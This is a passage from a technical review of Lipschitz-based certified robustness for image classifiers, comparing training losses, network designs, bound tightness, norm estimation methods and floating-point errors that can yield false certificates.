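LipConv-20, CPL-XL and SLL-XL are 1-Lipschitz networks with 20, 85 and 85 layers respectively. CLL raised certified accuracy for every network in the table except SLL-XL on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, SLL-XL gained only 0.1 percentage points at either radius. The gains tend to be larger at 108/255 than at 36/255. This difference is greatest for CPL-XL on CIFAR-100, where CLL's target distance of 1.0 was far larger than any test radius.

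Some of the published numbers need correcting. The paper's results table gives 77.6% as the accuracy of 4C3F with CLL, but the nine individual runs average 77.3%, slightly below GloRo. For 8C2F with CLL on Tiny-ImageNet, the paper's text gives a constant of 7.3, while its table has 10.6. The table is probably right, because the formula that fits the other runs yields 10.6 for the listed settings. That would make the increase over GloRo closer to threefold than to the "doubling" in the text. The paper also reports a gain of 3.5 percentage points at 36/255 for LipConv-20 on Tiny-ImageNet, but the actual difference is 5.0 points, or 4.5 when compared with the 10-layer version, which did slightly better under the original loss.

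A separate Tiny-ImageNet run used a larger target and a less steep loss (ε = 1.0, s = 4.4). The 8C2F network then reached 33.5% accuracy, with 25.3% of the images certified at 36/255 and 13.8% at 108/255. The best competing network in the paper, a 1-Lipschitz design with 39 million parameters, reached 33.4%, 24.7% and 13.4%. This was a strong result in 2023 for a network with only 4.3 million parameters and no hard constraint on its layers.

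Part of the improvement over GloRo may come from a tighter bound. To measure tightness, Losch and colleagues took 4,000 pairs of training images, adjusted both images in each pair to maximize the change in logits per unit of distance, and divided the largest rate they found by the proven bound. CLL raised this ratio from 71% to 80% on 4C3F and from 53% to 64% on 8C2F. A tighter bound increases certified radii even if the decision boundary does not move. Accuracy under attack would show whether the boundary had also moved further from the images, but Losch and colleagues do not report it for these networks.

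The comparisons with 1-Lipschitz networks also change the last layer. The original methods constrained or normalised it, but Losch and colleagues left it unconstrained when they trained with CLL because this gave "a slight edge". The gains for LipConv-20 and CPL-XL therefore can't be attributed to the loss alone. The cleanest comparison in the table is on 4C3F, where GloRo and CLL had the same architecture and the same training target of 0.15.

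They also trained 4C3F with both losses at larger targets and measured certified accuracy at the training target itself. CLL was ahead at all six:

| Target and test radius | GloRo | CLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 58.8% | 60.6% |
| 0.25 | 49.6% | 51.6% |
| 0.50 | 35.9% | 37.0% |
| 0.75 | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| 1.00 | 21.2% | 22.5% |
| 1.25 | 16.9% | 17.4% |

The advantage is small but consistent, between 0.5 and 2.0 percentage points. CLL also converged faster than GloRo on this network when both kept their target fixed throughout training.

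### Varying one setting at a time

With ε fixed at 0.15 on 4C3F, raising p from 0.01 to 0.8 reduced ordinary accuracy from 80% to 68%. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose to a peak of 61.9% at p = 0.4, then fell. At that peak, s was 9.2, compared with 35 at p = 0.01.

The offset can also be adjusted separately. Increasing it from 0.15 to 0.2 with s fixed raised certified accuracy by 0.6 percentage points to 62.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.4 points.

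GloRo training cancels such a change in steepness by changing K. When Losch doubled GloRo's logits inside the loss, K settled at 3.7 instead of 7.4, and halving them raised it to 14.8. CLL prevents this because it divides the score by K before applying s.

Dividing by K creates a new problem, however, since nothing in the main part of the loss then determines the scale of the network. The penalty λK² is there to keep K from growing without limit. For 4C3F, certified accuracy hardly changed for λ between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴, even though K varied by orders of magnitude. It dropped substantially at 10⁻³ and above, and again at 10⁻¹¹ and below. (The paper's main text puts the upper end of the safe range at 10⁻³, but its supplement counts that value among the failures.)

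Losch and colleagues attribute the failure at large λ to the network's reduced complexity. This cannot be the full explanation, because shrinking the outputs lowers K without affecting the main part of the loss. The harm more likely comes from the training procedure. They do not explain the failure at small λ. K may grow so large that ordinary weight updates become too small relative to the weights, though this is untested. Adam, the optimizer they used, takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the size of the gradient, so very large weights would change direction slowly.

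### Does a larger constant help?

The two-moons experiment supports the claim for data that a network can separate with the full target margin. There, a steeper loss penalized violations more heavily, and the network was able to remove them all. The evidence differs for photographs, where many images miss the target. Losch and colleagues trained 8C2F on Tiny-ImageNet with 25 combinations of ε and p, using one random seed for each. Sorting some of these runs by s shows the pattern.

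| s | ε | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 1.0 | 32.1% | 25.2% | 14.5% |
| 3.9 | 0.75 | 32.4% | 25.1% | 14.1% |
| 7.4 | 0.5 | 37.1% | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| 7.6 | 1.0 | 37.2% | 25.9% | 12.0% |
| 14.7 | 0.25 | 42.0% | 25.1% | 7.9% |
| 15.2 | 0.5 | 40.7% | 24.8% | 9.4% |
| 50.7 | 0.15 | 45.3% | 18.5% | 2.7% |

As s grows, accuracy rises and certified accuracy at the larger radius falls. At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy changes little over a wide range of s and then drops. Béthune and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the temperature of 1-Lipschitz networks. Once the target distance is large, it has little influence of its own. Runs with ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.0 gave almost identical results when their s was almost the same.

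The paper's example of a larger constant improving everything is weaker evidence. Moving from ε = 0.5 and s = 7.4 to ε = 0.75 and s = 8.0 raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.3 points, but left certified accuracy at 108/255 unchanged. Each figure comes from a single run. When the same network was trained with nine seeds at other settings, these measures had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 points.

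GloRo's result on the same network also shows that a constant of 3.9 did not limit 8C2F to the 32.4% accuracy that CLL reached, since GloRo reached 39.5% with the same constant. The two runs used different targets and losses (GloRo's included the TRADES-like term), and they ended at different points of the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness. At GloRo's target of 0.15, all five CLL runs were more accurate than GloRo but certified fewer images at 36/255, between 18.5% and 22.5% compared with 23.9%. CLL certified more images at a similar accuracy only with a larger target. The better balance thus came from a particular combination of target and steepness, which was accompanied by a larger constant.

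The lack of a gain on SLL-XL supports this reading. Its original training already used Prach and Lampert's loss, which combines an offset with a chosen temperature. If K is 1, setting their offset to ε and their temperature to σ makes that loss equal to CLL multiplied by σ, so both losses favour the same network. Losch and colleagues attribute the result to this similarity and call CLL a generalization of the earlier loss. On CIFAR-10 the constant still rose from 6.7 to 10.6, and certified accuracy did not improve at any radius. For a 1-Lipschitz network, then, CLL should help mainly if the previous loss had no offset or a badly chosen temperature. For a network whose K changes during training, CLL keeps the target and the steepness constant in input distance, which Prach and Lampert's loss does not.

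All of these results come from the group that proposed the loss. Losch repeats the 2023 paper's experiments and gives more of the underlying numbers, but there appear to be no independent replications yet.

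## Which samples should get the margin, and how much does the loss add?

CLL applies one target distance and one steepness to every training sample. When a network cannot meet the target for all of them, the shape of the loss determines which samples gain distance. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* argues that this always happens with Lipschitz networks because their capacity is limited. The paper's bound is too loose to prove this, but a network can still fall short of the target because two images with different labels have to share the distance between them.

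### EMMA: an offset for each rival class

Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA) is a loss from 2023 that raises the logit of every wrong class before computing cross-entropy:

log(1 + the sum over all rivals j of e^(f_j + ε_j·K_yj − f_y)).

K_yj is the pairwise Lipschitz constant and ε_j is the distance required from class j. The offsets change during training, and the user sets only their maximum, ε. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) sets this maximum to 1.5 times the test radius in its ImageNet experiments.

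GloRo's extra logit depends only on the most threatening rival, so the whole offset moves to another class whenever that rival changes. EMMA penalizes all rivals at once, which should make training more stable. For the image with logits (3.0, 2.0, 0.5) and pairwise constants 2.4 and 2.8, at a full target of 0.5, EMMA raises the second logit to 3.2 and the third to 1.9. Its loss is 0.94, compared with GloRo's 0.98, but it pushes the third logit down about four times as hard (a slope of 0.13 instead of 0.03).

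With two classes and a full offset, EMMA reduces to log(1 + e^(εK − M(x))), where K is the pairwise constant. If training can change K, then K again acts as a learned inverse temperature.

### Logit annealing: less weight for wide margins

The logit annealing loss adds one factor to Prach and Lampert's loss for 1-Lipschitz networks. If p is the probability of the true class after applying their offset (here ξ) and temperature (here T), the loss is

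−T · (1 − p)^β · log p.

With β = 0, this is Prach and Lampert's loss. The factor (1 − p)^β comes from the focal loss, which was developed for object detection. This factor shrinks as the sample's margin grows, and it depends only on the current margin, not on how long training has run.

For two classes, differentiating the loss shows how strongly it pushes the logit margin up:

(1 − p)^β · (1 − p + β·p·log(1/p)).

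The table gives this push relative to its value at the decision boundary, for the paper's default settings ξ = 2 and T = 0.75. The paper uses β = 5.

| Logit margin | Certified radius if K = 1 | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

An offset of 2 corresponds to a target distance of 1.41, more than three times the largest common test radius. No training image in the paper had a logit margin above 2.0, so none exceeded this target. The annealing factor has an effect only because it starts to reduce the push well before the target. β = 5 acts much like a lower target with a sharper drop, while β = 1 barely differs from the loss without annealing.

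The paper presents its loss as a replacement for Singla and colleagues' margin bonus, γ·max(0, M(x)). One of its objections is that the bonus's slope grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches one, so confident samples dominate the batch. The slope with respect to the probability does grow this way, because the probability hardly changes once the margin is wide. But a network outputs logits, and the slope with respect to the logit margin is always γ for correctly classified samples. The bonus still has a milder version of the problem, because the slope of cross-entropy is close to zero for a confident sample and the constant γ makes up nearly all of the total. The paper is also right that the slope jumps by γ at the decision boundary.

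### Dynamic margin maximization: a penalty on short distances

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* keeps ordinary cross-entropy and adds a penalty on the certified radius. For sample x, the loss is

cross-entropy + λ·g(R),

where g is a decreasing function and the second term applies only to correctly classified samples. The certified radius is a minimum over all rival classes, which has no gradient where two rivals tie. The paper therefore uses a smooth lower bound:

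R = −(1/t) · log(the sum over all rivals j of e^(−t·(f_y − f_j)/K_yj)).

With C classes, R is at most the certified radius and falls short of it by no more than log(C − 1)/t. The image in the EMMA example has distances of 0.417 and 0.893 from its two rivals. With t = 10, R is 0.416, but with t = 1 it is −0.07, which is useless as an estimate of the radius. As in EMMA, every rival contributes to the gradient.

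CLL uses the same quantity. If t equals the inverse temperature s, its multiclass loss is log(1 + e^(s·(2ε − R))), which is one possible choice of g. But CLL has no separate cross-entropy term, and it also applies to misclassified samples.

The shape of g determines which samples benefit most. If g is a straight line, every correctly classified sample gets the same push. If g is steep near zero and flat further out, samples close to the boundary get a stronger push. The paper takes the idea of favouring these samples from earlier work, which searched iteratively for the nearest boundary point and so had no guaranteed lower bound on the distance.

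If the penalty leaves out misclassified samples and g(0) is positive, a sample's loss jumps up when the network starts to classify it correctly. The jump does not affect gradient descent, which uses only the slope on either side.

The method also computes a tighter Lipschitz bound. For example, the function x − ReLU(x) has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, but the usual bound adds 1 for x and 1 for the ReLU, which gives 2. Since ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, the function can be rewritten as x/2 − |x|/2. Each part has a constant of 1/2, so the bound becomes 1. Halving the bound doubles every certified radius without moving the decision boundary, so comparing the complete method with another one cannot show how much the loss contributes.

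### The push on different samples

The next table compares the losses for two classes, a target distance of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 10 (for EMMA, K = 10). It gives each loss's slope, divided by the inverse temperature, at four signed distances from the boundary. EMMA has two rows because its offsets vary. In the second, training caps the offset at the sample's current distance, much as the stabilizing factor of Tsuzuku and colleagues does. The last row shows only the penalty term, with g(R) = e^(−5R) as an example and scaled to 1 at the boundary. Cross-entropy adds its own slope to this.

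| Loss | −0.2 (misclassified) | 0.1 (far inside) | 0.45 (just inside) | 1.0 (far outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, full offset | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.007 |
| EMMA, capped offset | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Logit annealing, β = 5 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 0.23 | practically 0 |
| Distance penalty | 0 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.007 |

All of these losses nearly ignore the sample far outside the margin and differ mainly in how they treat the two samples inside it. Logit annealing and the distance penalty push the sample far inside the margin more than five times as hard as the one that has almost reached the target. EMMA's ratio is 1.6 with the full offset and 1 with the capped offset.

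The better choice depends on the test radius. If the radius is 0.1, the sample at 0.45 is already certified and only the sample at 0.1 needs a larger margin. If the radius is 0.5, a small increase in the margin of the sample at 0.45 would add to certified accuracy, whereas the sample at 0.1 may never reach 0.5.

### Experiments that change only the loss

The most direct tests of logit annealing use LipConvNet, a small 1-Lipschitz network made of orthogonal convolutions. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* builds this network from the block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers it introduces. Each layer multiplies by the matrix I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector keeps its length. The following results are for a network with ten layers and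 32 initial channels, with cross-entropy first and logit annealing second in each cell.

| Test set | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5% → 76.9% | 62.1% → 63.4% | 44.8% → 47.2% | 29.2% → 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.5% → 48.6% | 34.1% → 35.4% | 22.6% → 24.5% | 14.4% → 16.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.0% → 39.4% | 26.3% → 28.1% | 17.0% → 18.2% | 10.3% → 11.6% |

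On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell while certified accuracy rose. A change of temperature can have the same effect, so logit annealing may only have moved the network along the usual trade-off between the two. On the other two datasets neither measure fell, which is better evidence of an improvement. But the comparison favours logit annealing, because the researchers tuned its three settings on CIFAR-100 with this same network and report no such tuning for cross-entropy. A well-chosen temperature alone might have narrowed the gap.

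The gains over cross-entropy with a margin bonus were smaller. Across the paper's 16 combinations of dataset, layer type and width, logit annealing raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0 to 1.1 percentage points, with an average of 0.6. At 108/255, the change ranged from −0.1 to +0.7 points.

The annealing factor seems to matter little. On CIFAR-100, as β rose from 1 to 7, certified accuracy stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% at radius 36/255 and fell steadily from 17.2% to 16.1% at radius 108/255. Since the loss with β = 1 is close to Prach and Lampert's, most of the gain over cross-entropy probably comes from the offset and temperature. A run with β = 0 would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

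The certified radii shifted in the intended direction. On CIFAR-100, the median radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the added margin bonus and 0.284 with logit annealing. These medians appear to cover only correctly classified images, since fewer than a quarter of all test images have a radius of at least 0.284. The margin bonus produced the widest spread of radii, with a variance of 0.100 compared with 0.080 for logit annealing. This is consistent with how the bonus works, since it pushes samples with constant strength even when they are already far from the boundary.

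The paper also tested the loss on larger networks. These include BRONet, the paper's own design, which uses BRO layers in most of the network, and LiResNet, the residual network introduced with EMMA. The table gives the change in percentage points from adding logit annealing.

| Network and test set | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-M (37 million parameters), CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
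| BRONet-L (68 million), CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| BRONet-L, CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| BRONet (75 million), Tiny-ImageNet | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| BRONet (86 million), ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| LiResNet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |

These networks use logit annealing together with EMMA. The Lipschitz constant of BRONet's first layer is not fixed, and EMMA's offsets keep it low. EMMA's maximum target is 108/255 on the CIFAR datasets. The paper does not name the loss used for its baseline results, but it is probably EMMA alone, because the rest of the training follows LiResNet's recipe.

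On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, accuracy and all three certified accuracies rose by up to about two points. On CIFAR-10, the smaller BRONet lost more certified accuracy at the largest radius than it gained at the smallest. The paper acknowledges that its results are less consistent at large radii. It attributes the larger gains on harder datasets to the network's limited capacity, but these datasets also differ in number of classes, image size and amount of training data.

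### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt is a 1-Lipschitz network with up to two billion parameters. Its training procedure updates each orthogonal matrix directly and keeps it orthogonal, rather than computing it from unconstrained parameters. This takes little enough computation for very large networks. LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some of its channels one position up, down, left or right, instead of using convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only when it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. They train LipNeXt with EMMA.

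In the table, BRONet uses logit annealing combined with EMMA, and LipNeXt uses EMMA alone. Generated images are extra training images that a diffusion model produced.

| Test set | Network and parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
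| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68 million | no | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68 million | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
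| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet, 75 million | no | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on all four datasets, although it uses the older loss. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's 2022 network still leads among those trained without generated images, with 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

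Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 percentage points on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. That lead holds only over older networks and those trained without generated images. BRONet, trained with two million generated images, reached 40.7% certified accuracy, half a point less than LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

They also trained separate ImageNet networks for a radius of 1, a common choice in work on randomized smoothing. The largest LipNeXt reached 41.0% accuracy and certified 22.4% of the images, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for a LiResNet with 51 million parameters. Comparisons with randomized smoothing at this radius need some care, because smoothing takes so long that researchers typically test it on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images, according to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*.

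### Loss, layers, size and data

Several causes contribute to these figures, but some experiments change only one, or nearly so. The table gives the resulting change in certified accuracy, in percentage points.

| What changed | Network and test set | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: logit annealing added | LiResNet, ImageNet | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| Pooling: fixed instead of learned | LiResNet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +0.1 |
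| Layers: BRO instead of Lipschitz-regularized | LiResNet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Size: 64 to 256 million parameters | LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | +2.0 | −2.6 |
| Size: 64 to 256 million parameters | LipNeXt, Tiny-ImageNet | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| Data: two million generated images added | BRONet, ImageNet | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Data: generated images added | LipNeXt (256 million), CIFAR-10 | +6.0 | +11.6 |

The first three rows are successive steps from LiResNet to BRONet. On ImageNet, the loss accounted for more than half of the 2.3-point total gain at 36/255. The order of the steps could affect this split, though the loss adds almost the same amount (+1.2) when it is added last.

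The type of layer can matter more than those steps suggest. In another experiment, the researchers kept LiResNet's overall design, the logit annealing loss and the generated images, and changed only the type of convolutional layer. Networks with seven different types certified between 76.4% and 78.3% of the CIFAR-10 images at 36/255. Memory limits may explain part of this range, because three types needed so much memory that the researchers had to use fewer layers.

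At a similar size, LipNeXt certified more images than BRONet at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the version with 64 million parameters led by 0.6 points at 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255. The models were trained with different losses, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap. Against BRONet without logit annealing, LipNeXt leads by 1.0 and 2.9 points at the same two radii. If that BRONet used EMMA alone, both models had the same loss, and the difference comes from the architecture and its training procedure.

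The clearest results on size come from LipNeXt networks that Hu and colleagues trained on 400 ImageNet classes and tested at a radius of 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. This multiplied the number of parameters by 16, so each doubling of parameters added about 1.8 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points, and 128 layers did no better than 64.

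On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt gained accuracy but lost 2.6 points of certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Hu and colleagues report that enlarging it further lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Hu, Leino and colleagues had earlier written, in *Effectively Leveraging Capacity for Improved Deterministic Robustness Certification*, that the best methods tended to underfit rather than overfit, and that robustness needs more capacity and more data than ordinary training. The newer result qualifies that diagnosis, since data had become the limit on CIFAR-10 at 256 million parameters.

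Generated images removed much of that limit. They raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255, far more than any change of loss has achieved on this dataset. They also made further growth useful, as doubling the network to 512 million parameters then added 2.5 and 0.9 points at these radii. BRONet's gains on CIFAR-10 were similar, at 7.7 and 12.0 points, but its batch size and weight decay also changed. On ImageNet these two settings stayed the same, so the 3.1-point gain measures the effect of data more cleanly.

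Changing the loss still helped when the training data included generated images. On CIFAR-10 with four million generated images, adding logit annealing to LiResNet made no difference at 36/255 but gained 1.1 points at 108/255. On ImageNet with generated images, it gained 1.0 and 1.7 points.

Neither paper shows which loss is best for the strongest networks. LipNeXt's ablations vary the activation, the shifts, the padding and the optimizer, but not the loss, so they don't show whether logit annealing would improve it. Some of these changes have effects as large as the loss does. For example, replacing LipNeXt's activation with MinMax lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 points. The logit annealing experiments don't include CLL or the distance penalty. A fair comparison would train the same network with each loss on the same data, tune each loss's target and temperature,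 and plot the whole trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy.

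## When is the guaranteed distance too small to be useful, or wrong?

Every certified accuracy depends on the computed bound K. If K is much larger than the true Lipschitz constant, the guarantee holds but covers only a small part of the distance to the decision boundary. If K is smaller than the true constant, the stated distance may be false. Researchers notice a loose bound because it lowers certified accuracy, but they can easily miss one that is too small because it raises certified accuracy.

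### Where the distance goes

Tsuzuku and colleagues split the loss of distance into steps. For an image with logit margin M, and leaving out constant factors such as √2,

M/(computed bound) ≤ M/(true global constant) ≤ M/(local constant) ≤ distance to the boundary.

The local constant is the steepest rate of change in a region around the image. For a deep network, only the first of these four quantities is easy to compute, so Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the others on MNIST. They used the largest gradients they could find for the two constants and the shortest perturbation that the DeepFool attack found for the distance. The table gives the factor lost at each step.

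| Step | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound instead of global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global instead of local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant instead of attack distance | 1.82 | 1.15 |

The factors multiply to about 82 for the ordinary network and 1.7 for the margin-trained one. Nearly all the looseness in the ordinary network came from multiplying the layer norms. Switching from a global to a local constant would have lengthened its radii by only 13%. A perfect local constant would still have left a factor of 1.82, because the logit gap rarely shrinks at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary, though DeepFool may also have missed shorter perturbations. The same factor was above 2.4 in a network trained against attacks.

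The steepest gradient found may be well below the true constant, which would make the factor of 39.9 too high and the factor of 1.82 too low. The product of the two factors is more reliable because both constants cancel, so it directly compares the certified radius with the attack distance.

### Why training on the bound tightens it

Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 1, and the next multiplies the results by 0.1 and 1. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the layer norms are 10 and 1, so their product gives a bound of 10. Two layers that multiply everything by 1 compute the same function with a bound of 1. Ordinary cross-entropy is the same for both versions, but a loss that contains the bound K is lower for the second, so training can move towards it. Every certified radius then grows tenfold without moving the decision boundary.

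Leino and colleagues measured how tight the bound becomes in GloRo networks by searching for the steepest slopes, both over the whole input space and near each test image.

| Test set | Computed bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Steepest slope near a test image, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

The steepest slope found anywhere was 83%, 70% and 47% of the bound on the three datasets. Near the test images, the average slope was between 6% and 35% of the bound. In ordinary networks this share was almost zero. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an average slope of 96 near a test image, while its bound was about 12 million.

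The true global Lipschitz constant lies between the steepest slope found and the computed bound. If it were as low as 11.0 on CIFAR-10, using it would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, according to Leino and colleagues. No tighter global bound could raise this network's certified accuracy above 64%.

We can also measure a bound's looseness by counting undecided images, those that are neither certified nor successfully attacked. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, did this for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with GloRo's method. The global bound certified 46.1% of the test images at a radius of 0.141, and attacks changed the label of at least 33.4% within that distance. The remaining 20.5% were undecided.

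### What local bounds add and cost

Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee is a local bound, which leaves out steep regions that a small perturbation cannot reach. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) uses such bounds during training. But each image needs its own bound, so training takes more memory and every new input requires a new computation.

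Leino and colleagues compared GloRo with BCP, the local-bound method that certified 51.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. On CIFAR-10, BCP took 47.5 seconds per pass through the training data and used 12.7 MB of memory per image, while GloRo took 6.9 seconds and used 3.6 MB. GloRo made four times as many passes, so total training time differed less, at about 1.5 hours for GloRo and 2.6 hours for BCP. On Tiny-ImageNet, BCP used 715 MB per image and GloRo used 10.4 MB.

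BCP took only 5.8 seconds to certify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 0.4 seconds for GloRo. The extra computation for local bounds is therefore a greater obstacle in training than in testing. Leino and colleagues suggest keeping the global bound and using a slower method only for images that the global bound cannot certify.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

A Lipschitz bound can also be too small. Power iteration estimates a layer's spectral norm by measuring how much the layer stretches one particular vector, so the estimate can never exceed the true norm. Stopping early leaves the estimate too low, which makes the certified radius too large.

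Small errors compound over many layers. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, the computed K is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 times the correct product, and every radius is about 22% too long. An image with a provable radius of 0.12 would then get a computed radius of 0.147 and wrongly pass the usual test at 0.141.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each step replaces the current matrix A with AᵀA, which squares all its singular values. If A_n is the matrix after n steps, then

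‖W‖ ≤ ‖A_n‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others, so the bound tightens quickly. The table compares the two methods on a matrix with spectral norm 1, which multiplies one coordinate by 1 and the other by 0.9. Power iteration starts from a vector with two equal coordinates.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
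| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.00002 |

Stopping Gram iteration early can make the certified radii smaller but not false. Power iteration is still suitable for training, because an underestimate does no harm if a valid upper bound replaces it afterwards. For certification, Leino and colleagues run power iteration until it converges.

The estimate can be too low even after the vector has converged. A normalization layer multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, so the vector settles on the coordinate with the largest factor. If training later makes another factor larger, the vector doesn't move, because it has no component in the new direction. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this by slightly perturbing the vector at every step. They also derive a correction that turns the estimate into an upper bound with a known probability. That guaranteed probability is only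 about 20% with one random starting vector, but using the largest corrected value from 128 starting vectors reduces the chance of failure to below 10⁻¹².

A radius computed from an underestimated K can still be correct. If the true Lipschitz constant is 70% of the product of the layer norms, a K at 82% of that product is still large enough, and the radius of 0.147 is correct, though unproven. Training that tightens the bound leaves less room for such an underestimate, so accurate norms matter most for the networks with the best certificates.

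### A verified certifier

Programming errors can also produce false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certification programs were unsound in ways that an attacker could exploit. According to Brau and colleagues, one of these programs was the reference implementation of GloRo. In one demonstration, a model appeared to be certified on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, despite adversarial examples within that distance. Leino and colleagues had reported a certified accuracy of 62.8% at this radius. The flaws appear only in certain circumstances, so the demonstration does not show that their figure is wrong.

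Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its result. Bounding the norm of their CIFAR-10 network's input layer this way took tens of hours. The proof also assumes that the network itself calculates with exact real numbers, which no deployed network does.

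### Rounding inside the network

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Rounding can change each result by about 0.000006% of its size in the 32-bit format (float32) and by about 0.05% in the 16-bit format (float16). A network that rounds has no useful Lipschitz constant, because two almost identical inputs can round to different values and give outputs that differ by a fixed amount.

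Murray tested whether the global bound is loose enough to absorb these errors. Murray found false certificates for all three image networks that Tobler and colleagues had used, but only at radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. When the same networks ran in float16, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the usual test radii, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates in float32.

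An attacker who controls the weights can cause false certificates at those radii too. Murray added one million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the changes almost cancel, and K stays the same because it does not depend on added constants. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a signal of 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125 after the addition, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125.

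The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within that distance that the network labeled differently. Similar changes led to 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. The search may have missed other false certificates.

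### What the floating-point certifier checks

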